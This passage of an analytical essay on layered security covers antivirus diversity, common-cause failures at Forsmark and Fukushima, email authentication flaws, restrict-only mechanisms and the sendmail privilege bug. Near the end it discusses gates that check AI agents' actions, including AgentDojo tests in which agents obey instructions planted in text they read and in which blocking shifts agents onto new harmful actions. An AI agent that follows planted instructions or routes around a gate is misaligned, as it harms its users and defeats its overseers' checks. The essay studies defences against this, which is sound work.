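Bishop and colleagues didn't test for independence, but their results allow a rough check. In 131 pairs, both engines missed the same 0.1% or more of the tests. If failures were independent, that much overlap would require each engine to miss at least 1% of the tests by itself. Ten engines did, so at most 45 pairs could meet that condition. At least 86 pairs therefore missed more tests together than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict.

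Those 131 pairs, two-fifths of the total, also did worse than the best single engine, which missed only 0.027% of the tests.

Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the study with 922 samples from August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines. This time fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of trios detected every sample. Six was the smallest set size at which more than half of the sets detected every sample.

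This does not necessarily mean that engines had become more alike, because a single sample that both engines miss ends a pair's perfect record. At least one sample got past 31 of the 35 engines, which alone rules out a perfect record for 465 of the 595 possible pairs, however well they did on everything else. In the 2011 study, no sample got past more than 14 of the 26 engines on any one day. A few hard-to-detect samples can therefore determine how useful diversity appears, as one would expect if attacks vary a lot in difficulty.

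Both studies tested only the part of each product that compares files with a list of known malware, and neither measured how often the engines blocked harmless files. Cukier and colleagues did find that systems requiring two or three engines to flag a file, which an administrator might use to avoid false alarms, caught less malware than systems in which one engine was enough. The decoys gathered malware that was already spreading, so the results don't cover an attacker who tests new malware against both engines before releasing it.

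A second engine can also shorten the user's exposure when both engines miss a new sample at first, because the exposure ends once the faster vendor adds the sample to its list. Bishop and colleagues found that vendors differed considerably in how long this took, even for samples that most engines had difficulty detecting. Engines also sometimes stop recognising samples they previously caught, as one did with 139 samples in the later study, and another engine can still catch them.

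However, VirusTotal passes the samples it receives to all of the vendors. This improves detection across the industry, but it also means the engines in both studies were learning from a common supply of malware, including the samples the researchers submitted.

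## How do separate layers come to depend on one another?

A buyer comparing those antivirus engines would have seen that they came from competing companies, but not that they shared a supply of malware samples. Layers can also have a hidden dependence on the same power cable, supplier's default settings or administrator's password.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into two types. In a *cascading* failure, one component fails and brings down another. In a *common-external-cause* failure, something outside the components disables several of them. That describes how layers fail together, but a designer also needs to know where the connections come from. There are at least five sources:

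- Layers rely on the same service, such as power, identity or network, or stand in the same place.
- Layers have the same code, supplier or administrator.
- One layer skips a check because it trusts that another layer has made it.
- Two layers read the same message differently.
- People take less care because they know another safeguard exists.

### Shared power at Forsmark

Forsmark 1, a Swedish nuclear reactor, has four parallel emergency power systems, labelled A to D. Each has a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to keep vital equipment running without a break. Any two of the four can supply the plant.

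On 25 July 2006, one electrical disturbance disabled two of them. KSU (2007), Sweden's nuclear training and safety centre, published a second-by-second account, and the regulators gave theirs in SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007). The main steps were:

1. At 13:20, a mistake during work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit. The reactor's two turbine generators disconnected from the grid, and a brief surge of high voltage ran through the plant's internal network.
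2. Within two seconds, the UPS units in A and B had shut down, because the surge triggered the devices that protect them from damage. The units in C and D kept working.
3. All four diesel generators started automatically. Those in C and D connected to their networks, but those in A and B needed power from their own UPS to connect, and so they supplied nothing.
4. After 35 seconds, the loss of power to instruments in A and B triggered a full automatic shutdown of the reactor, as the designers had intended.
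5. Some control-room displays had also lost power, and the operators couldn't confirm that half of the control rods were in place. They concluded from neutron readings that the reactor had shut down.
6. After 22 minutes the operators restored power to A and B by hand, and after 45 minutes they confirmed that the reactor was stable.

The two working systems cooled the core adequately throughout, and no radioactive material escaped, but the plant had no spare system left.

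Both of Yellman's types appear here. The surge was an external cause that disabled two UPS units, and their failure then cascaded to two generators that had nothing wrong with them. The batteries were there to cover the gap until the generators took over, but the generators couldn't take over without the UPS. The batteries and generators therefore weren't independent layers of protection against a power cut, although they look like it.

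C and D may have survived largely by luck. KSU thinks small differences between the circuits probably made the surge milder there. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011), the plant's safety analysis had considered a loss of outside power together with the failure of one emergency system, so the real event was worse than the analysis had covered. The official event report, which the Laka Foundation reproduces, placed the event at level 1 on the seven-level international scale, then raised it to level 2 because of the common-cause failure.

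Earlier modernisation had made the plant more vulnerable. The UPS units had replaced mechanical equipment that withstood electrical disturbances better. In 2005 the plant had also installed new devices to disconnect the turbine generators when their frequency fell too low. Unlike the old devices, the new ones worked only if the three phases of the supply were in the right order. The phases were in the wrong order, and the tests after installation did not reveal this. KSU says that if the devices had worked, the networks behind the diesel generators would have received power automatically.

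Nord Pool (2006), the electricity exchange, reported that before the reactor could restart, the regulator required the plant to make the battery-backed network more resistant to surges and to secure the supply from the diesel generators. The event report describes one way to secure that supply. In two of the four systems, the device that measures the generator's speed would get its power from a different source. Strengthening the network makes the first failure less likely, while changing the power source stops the failure from spreading if it still happens.

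### One flood at Fukushima Daiichi

Layers can also share a location. When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the defensive layers at the Fukushima Daiichi plant initially worked. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started as planned after the earthquake cut every external power line.

About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. Most of the generators were in basements and stopped working. Many also relied on seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the pumps on the shore that supplied it.

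The plant did have some diversity. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator that needed no seawater pumps and stood above the basement in another building. The water didn't reach these generators, but it flooded the switchgear that connected them to the reactors' equipment, so they couldn't power it. The only generator that kept supplying power was an air-cooled one at Unit 6, whose switchgear stayed dry.

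The flood also disabled the batteries at Units 1 and 2, which left the operators without most of their instruments. Unit 3's batteries survived but eventually ran down, and all three reactor cores melted.

At both plants, working generators were useless because something between them and the equipment had failed. Adding air-cooled generators removed a shared dependence on seawater but left another in place. The IAEA's advisory group had warned of this kind of event in 1996.

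### The same design, supplier or administrator

Forsmark 2 had the same electrical design as Forsmark 1. It was shut down for refuelling during the incident, but SKI and SSI report that it was rated level 1 for its design alone. Oskarshamn 1, at a different plant with a different operator, had a similar UPS arrangement. Its operator shut it down and rebuilt the system, and the reactor didn't restart until January 2007.

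At Forsmark 1, the UPS units' protective devices used the settings the supplier had recommended. Four units with the same settings protect well against a random fault in one of them, but a surge outside the limits can switch off all four together. Software has the same problem when filters from two companies use the same library to unpack files. A flaw in that library affects both filters, however carefully the companies wrote the rest of their code.

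An advantage of sharing a design is that a lesson learned in one place applies in the others. Three days after the incident, the Swedish regulator asked every operator whether its reactors could withstand a similar event, and some shut units down as a result. But this helps only after someone has found the weakness, and only if the event that reveals it is as mild as this one.

A shared administrator can make layers depend on one another even when they have no components in common. Suppose a company buys a firewall and a malware scanner from different suppliers, and one employee manages both from the same laptop. An attacker who takes over the laptop can switch off both without finding a flaw in either.

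### Trusting a check that nobody made

Email shows how a layer can come to rely on work that another layer hasn't done. The original protocol for sending mail did nothing to verify the sender, so anyone could put any address on a message. Engineers later added three checks:

- *SPF* lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- *DKIM* lets the sending server add a cryptographic signature to parts of a message.
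- *DMARC* compares the domain in the sender's address that the reader sees with the domain that SPF or DKIM has verified.

*Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, calls these protocols "piecemeal" because each addresses slightly different threats in a slightly different way, and says the combination is hard to reason about.

A message needs to pass only one of SPF and DKIM, as long as the domains match. This is useful because forwarded mail, which arrives from the forwarder's server, often fails SPF but can still get through on DKIM. However, a forger can also pick the weaker check, so a second way to pass doesn't protect as well as a second layer that could only block messages.

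A receiving mail server that relies on the sending provider's signature also depends on the checks the provider made before signing. Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, found that some providers automatically signed their customers' messages without sufficiently checking the sender's address, so one customer could impersonate another. The receiving server correctly verified which provider had sent the message, but it treated the signature as evidence that the provider had also checked who wrote it.

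### Two readings of the same message

Most of the weaknesses that Chen and colleagues studied arose because programs interpreted the same message differently. A mail server has to identify a message's sender to verify it, and the reader's mail program has to identify the sender again to display a name. If the message is ambiguous, the server may verify one address while the program shows another. The reader then sees a forged sender that appears to be verified.

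This can happen even inside a single server. A message carries more than one sender identity, and the component that handles DMARC may rely on SPF having verified a particular one. But SPF may have verified a different one, in which case the DMARC component has to detect the mismatch itself.

Chen and colleagues tested 10 email providers and 19 mail programs, counting web interfaces as programs, and found 18 types of attack. Six of the ten providers had exploitable inconsistencies between components of their own servers. All ten were vulnerable to mismatches between server and mail program, and to attacks that reuse a genuinely signed message with misleading additions. The tests assumed that the impersonated organisations had set up all three checks correctly, so careful configuration would not have been enough to prevent these attacks. The counts cover providers with at least one weakness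 and don't measure the share of forged messages that would get through.

According to Chen and colleagues, the standards are often vague enough for two competent programmers to interpret them differently. Programs also traditionally accept malformed messages where possible, and two programs may repair the same message in different ways. Optional features add further differences. Each behaviour can look harmless to someone examining only one program.

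This complicates the advice to build layers by different methods. Differences help when two filters each judge a whole message and either can block it, because one may catch what the other misses. But when one program verifies a message and another acts on it, differences in how they read the message are dangerous, because the second may act on something the first never verified. Using the same code to read the message in both programs would prevent this, but a flaw in that code would affect both. The first program could instead pass the verified address to the second, which would have to trust it.

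### People who know there is a backup

People, unlike mechanical parts, may become careless when they have a backup. Scott Sagan of Stanford University made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after American officials rushed to add guards in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He described three ways in which adding guards might reduce security.

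The first is a common-mode error, in which one component disables the rest. Sagan gave the example of aircraft engines in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine has, say, a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing the plane is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. The equivalent among guards is an insider who helps the attackers, and each new recruit raises the chance of having one.

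Sagan's second mechanism is *social shirking*, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. His third is *overcompensation*, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected.

Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart during launch in January 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, with the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would make the first ring slow to seal. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster, at first supported a delay. By his account, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. But the cold had stiffened both rings, and both failed.

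In explaining the decision, the official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's routines had gradually made a known problem seem acceptable. Both explanations are compatible with Sagan's. A Thiokol manager later recalled asking what would happen if the first ring didn't seal, and the answer was that the second would. His recollection is good evidence that the backup influenced the decision, but it doesn't show that the managers would have insisted on a delay without the backup.

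There is less evidence about guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance and added other reasons why each guard might do worse when there are more of them. For instance, hurried hiring could weaken background checks, and longer shifts could leave guards tired. But he pointed out that nobody had published data on the size of any of these effects, and that the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers one assumes.

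In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the share of attacks stopped under each assumption, if one successful guard is enough to stop an attack and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
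|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and presumably find them useful. He also argued that adding guards can make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force could also assign two people to every critical task, which makes it harder for a single insider to do damage.

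Yellman, too, thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a site whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Their capacity to screen recruits stays fixed, so infiltrators get in, security falls, and the managers hire again. In the model, these insiders made the policy backfire and shirking made matters worse, but overcompensation alone didn't make it backfire. The simulation takes its mechanisms from Sagan, so it can show what follows from them but not how strong they are in practice.

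In *Insider Threats*, a 2017 CISAC talk, Sagan said the exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* does cite one database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That figure makes the risk from guards hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show how many thefts the guards prevented.

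Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to measure the effect of the number of guards. These exercises would probably underestimate shirking, because guards know when they are being tested.

### The same couplings in the document store

In the document store, the identity service is a shared service, like the power supply at Forsmark. If it is lost, at least the login remains in place. Other couplings between layers could do as much damage or more.

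If the same administrator can change the gateway's rules, reset store passwords and grant access to keys, an attacker who steals that administrator's account can get past all three layers. Giving the login its own password list doesn't help, because the attacker can reset a password.

The key server might also release keys for any request from the store, on the assumption that the store has already checked the user. Anyone who gets past the login then receives readable files, and the encryption protects only against someone who steals the disk.

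Layers can differ in how they read something as mundane as a username. Suppose the identity service treats "J.Smith" and "j.smith" as two people, a new employee and a lawyer, while the key server ignores capitalization. The new employee can then get keys to the lawyer's contracts, even though both programs are following their own rules correctly.

Finally, managers may stop removing former employees from the store's password list because the gateway keeps them out anyway. This causes no harm until the gateway fails, and then any former employee whose password still works can log in.

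### Should layers warn one another?

Many security practitioners want layers to interlock rather than stay as far apart as possible, so that when one detects something odd, it can alert the others. An unusual connection might cause the login system to require an extra code. A lightweight monitor that covers everything might trigger detailed recording that would use too many resources to run all the time.

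Linking layers in this way can greatly reduce an attacker's chances. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts against two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first blocked attempt suspends the account the attacker stole everywhere it is used, the chance falls to 1%, because only the first attempt can succeed.

People who argue for independent layers can accept this provided each layer still works when the alerts stop or are false. Whether that condition is strict enough depends on what counts as working.

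Suppose the document store's gateway blocks 70 of every 100 attacks, admits 20 with an alert, and admits 10 without one. The login stops 90% of the attacks that reach it with a password alone and 99% if it also asks for a one-time code, whether or not the gateway sent an alert. If the login uses only passwords, 3 attacks in 100 succeed. If it also asks for a code whenever it receives an alert, 1.2 succeed. If the alerts stop, 3 succeed again, so the company is no worse off than before it linked the layers.

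But at a company that already asked everyone for a code, only 0.3 in 100 attacks would have succeeded. If the company introduces alerts and then drops the code for ordinary logins to save its staff trouble, that figure rises to 1.2, or to 3 if someone silences the alerts. The login still stops most attacks, but it now depends on the gateway and is weakest against the attacks that the gateway missed. A layer should therefore get credit only for what it stops without alerts, and any improvement from alerts should count as a bonus.

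False messages need a different safeguard, which is to allow alerts only to make another layer stricter. An attacker who forges such an alert can't use it to get in, so the layers can exchange alerts and stay independent. A message that makes a layer less strict, such as "this user has already been checked", is far more dangerous, because whoever controls the sender can use it to get through the next layer. The email signatures involved the same misplaced trust.

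Even then, an attacker could forge alerts to suspend every employee's account. The contracts would stay secret, but the company couldn't work, and after a few days of this somebody may well switch the alerts off.

Designers also have to decide what a layer should do when it receives no signal. At Forsmark, the loss of power to two sets of instruments counted as a reason to shut the reactor down, which was safe, but the loss of the same supply also prevented two generators from connecting, which was not. A login could similarly default to the safe response by asking for a code whenever it receives nothing from the gateway. This would protect the store from an attacker who cuts the link, but would cause some inconvenience during ordinary network faults.

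## When is an added layer guaranteed not to make things worse?

Let A be the set of attacks that get past one layer and B the set that get past a second. If an attack has to get past both, only attacks in both sets, A∩B, succeed. Every attack in A∩B is also in A, so adding the second layer can't let in anything that the first would have stopped. This argument for monotonic improvement doesn't require the layers to be statistically independent.

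The argument holds for each attack separately, not just on average. The laboratory door improved only on average, because the owner loosened the camera's settings when adding the fingerprint reader. An impostor whose face passes only the loosened camera, and whose finger fools the reader, can now get in, and an adaptive attacker would look for such a person.

The proof assumes that the first layer still stops the same attacks after the second one arrives. Suppose instead that the first layer now lets through a different set, A′, and that the second layer makes some new attacks possible, C. The attacks that succeed are then (A′∩B)∪C, which means those that pass both layers plus the new ones. The guarantee holds if A′ and C are both contained in A. In practice that comes down to five conditions:

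1. The new layer can only refuse. If a website adds a fingerprint login but lets users choose between finger and password, an attacker can choose too.
2. It doesn't change what the other layers see or decide. A program that saves time by sending a malware scanner shortened copies of long files may cut off the part the scanner would have recognised.
3. It adds no new way in and reveals no secret. A monitor that records failed logins may also record passwords typed with one letter wrong, and anyone who reads its log can guess the real ones. Cryptographers meet a version of this condition when they require separate keys for each layer of encryption.
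4. Its own failure leaves the others working. If the monitor's log fills the disk, a scanner that needs the disk to unpack files stops too, and a mail server that delivers unscanned mail rather than lose it will then let everything through.
5. Nobody weakens another layer because of it, as the owner of the laboratory did.

In principle, an engineer can check the first four against a design. The fifth depends on what people do later, so no one can prove it from the mechanism alone.

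### Repairing a part and adding one

Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan, whose textbooks set out reliability theory, call a system *coherent* if repairing a part never causes the system to fail and every part makes a difference in at least one situation. Let xᵢ be 1 if part i works and 0 if it has failed, and let φ(x₁, …, xₙ) be 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't. The first condition means that changing any xᵢ from 0 to 1 never changes φ from 1 to 0.

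A layer "works" against a given attack if it stops that attack. When one working layer is enough to protect the system, the system's state φ is the largest of the layers' states xᵢ, and the system is coherent as long as no layer affects another.

But coherence concerns repairing an existing part, and adding a part can change the rule that φ describes. A majority vote among three programs is coherent, since correcting one program never spoils a correct result. Yet if a program that is right 90% of the time is combined with two that are each right half the time, and all three err independently, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Layers that can each block an attack avoid this problem because a missing layer has the same effect as one that stops nothing, so adding a layer is like repairing one. In a vote, a missing program has a different effect from one that is always wrong.

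Some parts of a security system grant access as well as refuse it, and repairing those parts can do harm. While the document store's key server is broken, it releases no keys, so a thief with a stolen employee account can't read the contracts. Once someone repairs the server, the thief can read them again.

### Designs that can only narrow access

Some widely used systems build the first condition into their rules for combining layers. A website can send the browser a *Content Security Policy*, a list of restrictions such as which servers the page may load scripts from, and a page can have several. Under W3C's draft web standard *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021), the browser starts with the result "Allowed" for each request. It then goes through the policies and changes the result to "Blocked" if the request violates any policy that the site has chosen to enforce, and no later step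 changes it back.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered several ways of resolving conflicts between policies and chose to allow only what every policy allows. It reasoned that the people who run a network are often not the people who write the web pages. Under this rule, the people who write a page can tighten the network's policy but can't loosen it.

The rule also makes policies easier to check. A page that embeds another page in a frame can require the embedded page to follow a certain policy. Under W3C's *Content Security Policy* rules for embedding, the browser only needs to find one policy that meets this requirement. It doesn't have to analyse the embedded page's other policies, because they can only restrict the page further.

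Linux combines its *seccomp* filters in a similar way. Each filter limits which system calls a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can add filters but can't remove them, and when several apply to the same call, the kernel follows the strictest. Linux Security Modules, a framework for adding access rules to the kernel, normally runs its checks after the ordinary permission checks have passed. A module can refuse the action, but its approval can't override another module's refusal.

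Macaroons enforce the same property with cryptography. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced them in *Macaroons* as access tokens similar to the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Unlike a cookie, a macaroon lets any holder add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on. The service that receives it grants a request only if every caveat holds.

The holder can't remove a caveat because of how the token is signed. The service starts with a secret key K and uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The signature of a macaroon for a storage service might develop like this:

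- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only blocks 100 to 500")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

The final token contains the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. Its holder can use s₂ as the key for a third caveat. Removing "read only" would require s₁, which the holder can't work out from s₂. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any change. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for such tokens and studies several constructions. However, a caveat restricts only the token it is added to, so someone who kept a copy of the earlier token still has the wider access.

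A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a user has logged in there. This created a possible new attack, which Birgisson and colleagues had to prevent. If a user sent the proof to a malicious service by mistake, that service could reuse it to meet the same requirement in a macaroon of its own. The user's software therefore ties each proof to one macaroon before sending it. Requiring every caveat to hold satisfies the first condition, but it wouldn't have prevented this attack, which violates the third.

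### The privilege that sendmail needed in order to be safe

A flaw disclosed in June 2000, involving the Linux kernel and the email delivery program sendmail, shows how a change that only removes privileges can still help an attacker.

The administrator account on a Linux machine, called *root*, can do almost anything. Ordinary users could start the mail program sendmail, but some of its work required root's powers, so its file carried a "setuid" mark. This mark makes the kernel run a program as the file's owner, here root, no matter who starts it. When sendmail no longer needed root's powers, it gave them up by calling a function also named setuid. This was a protective layer, because an attacker who misused sendmail after that point should have gained only an ordinary user's powers.

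Linux had meanwhile begun to divide root's power into separate permissions, called *capabilities*, so that a program could have one without the rest. Users could remove capabilities from the set their programs would inherit, and needed no special permission because they were only giving up power. One capability, CAP_SETUID, lets a program switch freely between user identities.

The attack combined these mechanisms:

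1. Someone with an ordinary account removes CAP_SETUID from the set that their programs inherit.
2. They start sendmail. The kernel runs it as root but limits its capabilities to the inherited set, so it has all of root's capabilities except CAP_SETUID.
3. Sendmail calls setuid to become the ordinary user. A running program has a *real* identity (who started it), an *effective* identity (whose permissions it is using) and a *saved* identity (one it may go back to). With CAP_SETUID, the call changes all three to the ordinary user. Without it, the call changes only the effective identity, and the saved one is still root.
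4. The call reports success. But the program can become root again whenever it asks, so an attacker who can influence what it does next may gain root's powers.

If sendmail tried to switch to a third user instead, the setuid call failed. A program that didn't check for failure would then keep running as root. Checking would have caught this case, but not the one in which the call reported success. LinuxSecurity quoted the kernel developer Alan Cox as saying that the flaw affected even programs "that check that the setuid call succeeded."

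The sendmail team reported in its advisory (Sendmail, 2000) that Wojciech Purczynski of Elzab Soft found the problem, which affected kernels up to version 2.2.15. The team released a version of sendmail that gives up root, then tries to get it back, and won't run if the attempt succeeds. The team warned that this protected only sendmail and that other programs were probably vulnerable too.

The proper fix came in kernel 2.2.16. It gave setuid-root programs every capability, whatever the user's inherited set contained, so the user could no longer take away any that mattered. But it also stopped programs from inheriting capabilities as the designers had intended. That feature returned only years later, when Linux could store capabilities with each program file.

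In terms of the set argument, the user's change made A′ larger than A. The kernel only blocked an action, as a restrict-only layer does, but that action was part of sendmail's own defence. Restricting what programs can do therefore does not always restrict what an attacker can do. It also matters who chooses the restriction. An administrator who removed CAP_SETUID from sendmail would at least have had a reason to test the result, but here an attacker chose the one capability whose loss was useful.

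Web pages could have the same problem. If an outside site could choose which of a page's scripts to block, it might block the one that removes malicious code from visitors' comments. Under the W3C rules for embedding, the embedded page must opt in to the restrictions.

### What no_new_privs changes

The sendmail case was dangerous because a user could restrict a program that would then run with more privileges than the user had. Linux had long blocked other routes to the same result one at a time. For example, ordinary users can't use *chroot*, which confines a program to one part of the file system, because a program running as root there might read a fake password file the user had planted.

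Linux 3.5, released in 2012, added a general solution, a setting called *no_new_privs*. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that any process can turn it on, every program the process starts inherits it, and nobody can turn it off. While it is on, starting a program can't give a process any power it didn't already have, and setuid marks have no effect.

If the attacker in the sendmail case had been required to turn on this setting first, sendmail would have started as an ordinary user. It couldn't have failed to give up root privileges because it would never have had them. It also couldn't have done any work that required them, so the setting suits only programs that don't need extra privileges.

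Linux requires ordinary users to set no_new_privs before they install seccomp filters, because those filters stay in force when one program starts another. Without this rule, a user could write a filter that skips the setuid call and reports success. Running sendmail under that filter would recreate much the same flaw.

The no_new_privs setting governs only what happens when a process starts a program, so a process that already has enough privilege can still change its identity in other ways. Although the setting was designed to make restrictions safe, it can also break the second condition by weakening another layer. Some security modules apply tighter rules when a particular program starts, and the Linux kernel documentation warns that they may not do so while no_new_privs is on. If a general-purpose launcher turns the setting on for every background service, some of those services may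 run under looser rules than the administrator intended.

### Checks that rewrite or score an action

Software that lets an AI agent place orders or send messages may run several checks before each action. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) proves a version of the set argument for such checks. If none of them rewrites the action or the information behind it, their order doesn't matter, repeating one changes nothing, and adding one never makes the outcome more permissive.

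The result fails if a check can correct an action instead of refusing it. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 1,000 parts, which its records list at $5 each. One layer enforces a spending limit of $6,000 and approves the order at $5,000. Another layer detects that the price is out of date and corrects it to $12. The order then goes out at $12,000, which no layer has approved. Besanson avoids this by making all the corrections first and then running every check again on the final action.

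Corrections can also interfere with one another. Suppose the spending layer reduces orders that are too large instead of blocking them. If the price correction runs first, the spending layer cuts the order to 500 parts, which cost $6,000. If the spending layer runs first, it cuts nothing because the total at the uncorrected price is within the limit, and the price correction again produces an order for $12,000. When Besanson tested two correcting layers on 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, changing their sequence changed the result in 86. Running all the checks again would catch the $12,000 order but block it, whereas correcting the price first would have produced an affordable order.

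Combining checks into a score can also break the guarantee. Suppose each of three checks gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the system allows any action that scores at least 2.5. A single refusal blocks an action, because the other two checks can contribute only 2. If someone adds a fourth check without raising the threshold, an action that one check refuses can score 3 and go through. In general, an action can go through despite a refusal if the combined weight of the other checks reaches the threshold, so anyone who adds a check to such a system needs to raise the threshold.

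### When blocking changes what an agent does next

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies which safety rules a gate can enforce on an AI agent by inspecting each action before it happens. It doesn't prove a general theorem about combining layers, but it gives bounds for a gate that blocks an action if any one of several judges flags it. For a single action, the gate's miss rate is at most that of its best judge, however strongly the judges' errors are related. This follows from the set argument, since the gate misses an action only when every judge misses it.

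The bound doesn't extend to a whole task, because an agent may respond to being blocked by trying something else. Ray describes two imaginary systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new harmful action. Their records from ungated runs would be the same, so testing a gate on such records can't show how well it will work in use.

The set argument still holds when a deliberate attacker tries another route after being blocked, because that route was already available and is therefore included in A. It can fail when an agent is following instructions that someone else planted, because the agent might never have taken the harmful step if the gate hadn't blocked an earlier one.

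Ray looked for this effect in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads while working. The agent attempted 389 combinations of task and attack with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With a more lenient gate, 29 succeeded only when it was absent and 22 only when it was present, so it created almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

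Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does, but some of them may have succeeded by chance. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded in one run of these 389 combinations and 38 in another, so outcomes vary even when the defences stay the same. The effect is plausible, but estimating its size would require several runs of each combination.

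### False refusals move the other way

The system blocks every request that at least one layer blocks, whether the request is legitimate or an attack. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of legitimate requests that two layers refuse, the system refuses F₁∪F₂, which contains both. Under this rule, adding a layer never reduces security, but it never reduces false refusals either.

The total false-refusal rate lies between the highest rate of any one layer and the sum of all the layers' rates. Ten layers that each refuse 2% of legitimate requests together refuse between 2% and 20% of them, or about 18% if their mistakes are independent. The total is lowest when the layers wrongly refuse the same requests.

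Two layers work best together when they miss different attacks but refuse the same legitimate requests. Ray points out that both can happen at once, because attacks and legitimate requests are separate groups. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks and refuse 2% of legitimate requests could together miss no attacks and refuse only 2% of legitimate requests. They could also miss 10% and refuse 4%. Measuring how much the layers overlap on attacks therefore doesn't show how much they overlap on legitimate requests.

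A second layer that uses the same information as the first also can't improve on the best possible rule for that information. Ray shows that for any given miss rate there is a lowest achievable rate of false refusals, and no combination of judges can go below it without additional information. It can therefore be better to give an existing layer more information than to add another layer that uses the same information.

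One of Ray's experiments used 123 pairs of actions that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A judge given only the action can do no better than chance at identifying the unauthorised one. When a 7-billion-parameter model was also given the instruction's source, it rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and rated the two actions equally in the rest, so extra information helps only if the layer can use it.

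False refusals can also reduce security directly. A gateway that wrongly blocks a software update leaves the server behind it with a known flaw, much as the kernel left sendmail able to regain root. If a layer blocks too much ordinary work, managers may exempt whole departments from it or loosen another layer to compensate, which breaks the fifth condition.

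## What does cryptography prove about combining protections?

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a combination of protections is at least as strong as its strongest part. This is most useful when nobody knows which part is strongest, because the combination stays secure as long as any one part does. But the proofs depend on how the parts are combined and on what the attacker can do, and they don't show that the parts' strengths multiply.

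### Encrypting a message twice

Some ciphers combine a message with a secret string of bits, using an operation called XOR that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. Encrypting 1101 with the same key gives 1011 again, so the second layer removes the first. In *Cascade Ciphers*, Maurer and Massey (1993) use this kind of example to show that no general guarantee is possible when the keys may be related. Their results apply only to *cascades*, which they define as series of ciphers whose keys are statistically independent.

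Even and Goldreich (1985), in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers*, had argued that a cascade is at least as hard to break as any cipher in it. Their proof turns an attack on the cascade into an attack on either cipher. For the second of two ciphers, it goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a method for breaking the cascade, given some messages and their encrypted versions.
2. To attack the second cipher alone, they choose a key for the first cipher themselves and put that cipher in front.
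3. They take the known inputs of the second cipher and run them backwards through the first. This gives them matching inputs and outputs for the whole cascade.
4. They use the method to recover the cascade's input, then encrypt it with the first cipher. The result is the input of the second cipher, which they wanted.

If the second cipher is hard to break, the cascade must therefore be hard to break too. A parallel argument covers the first cipher.

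Maurer and Massey found an unstated assumption in this proof. Real attackers often know something about the message, for instance that it is in English. But in step 3, the input of the artificial cascade is text that has been run backwards through a cipher and usually looks like gibberish. A method that relies on the message being English may fail on this cascade even though it works on the real one. The proof therefore covers attackers who know or choose whole blocks of input or output, but not those who exploit what the message probably contains. According to Maurer and Massey, most successful attacks in history exploited such knowledge.

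They give a small counterexample with an alphabet of four letters. Each cipher has two equally likely keys and encrypts a single letter.

| Input | First cipher, key 0 | First cipher, key 1 | Second cipher, key 0 | Second cipher, key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D |
| B | D | D | D | C |
| C | A | B | A | A |
| D | B | A | B | B |

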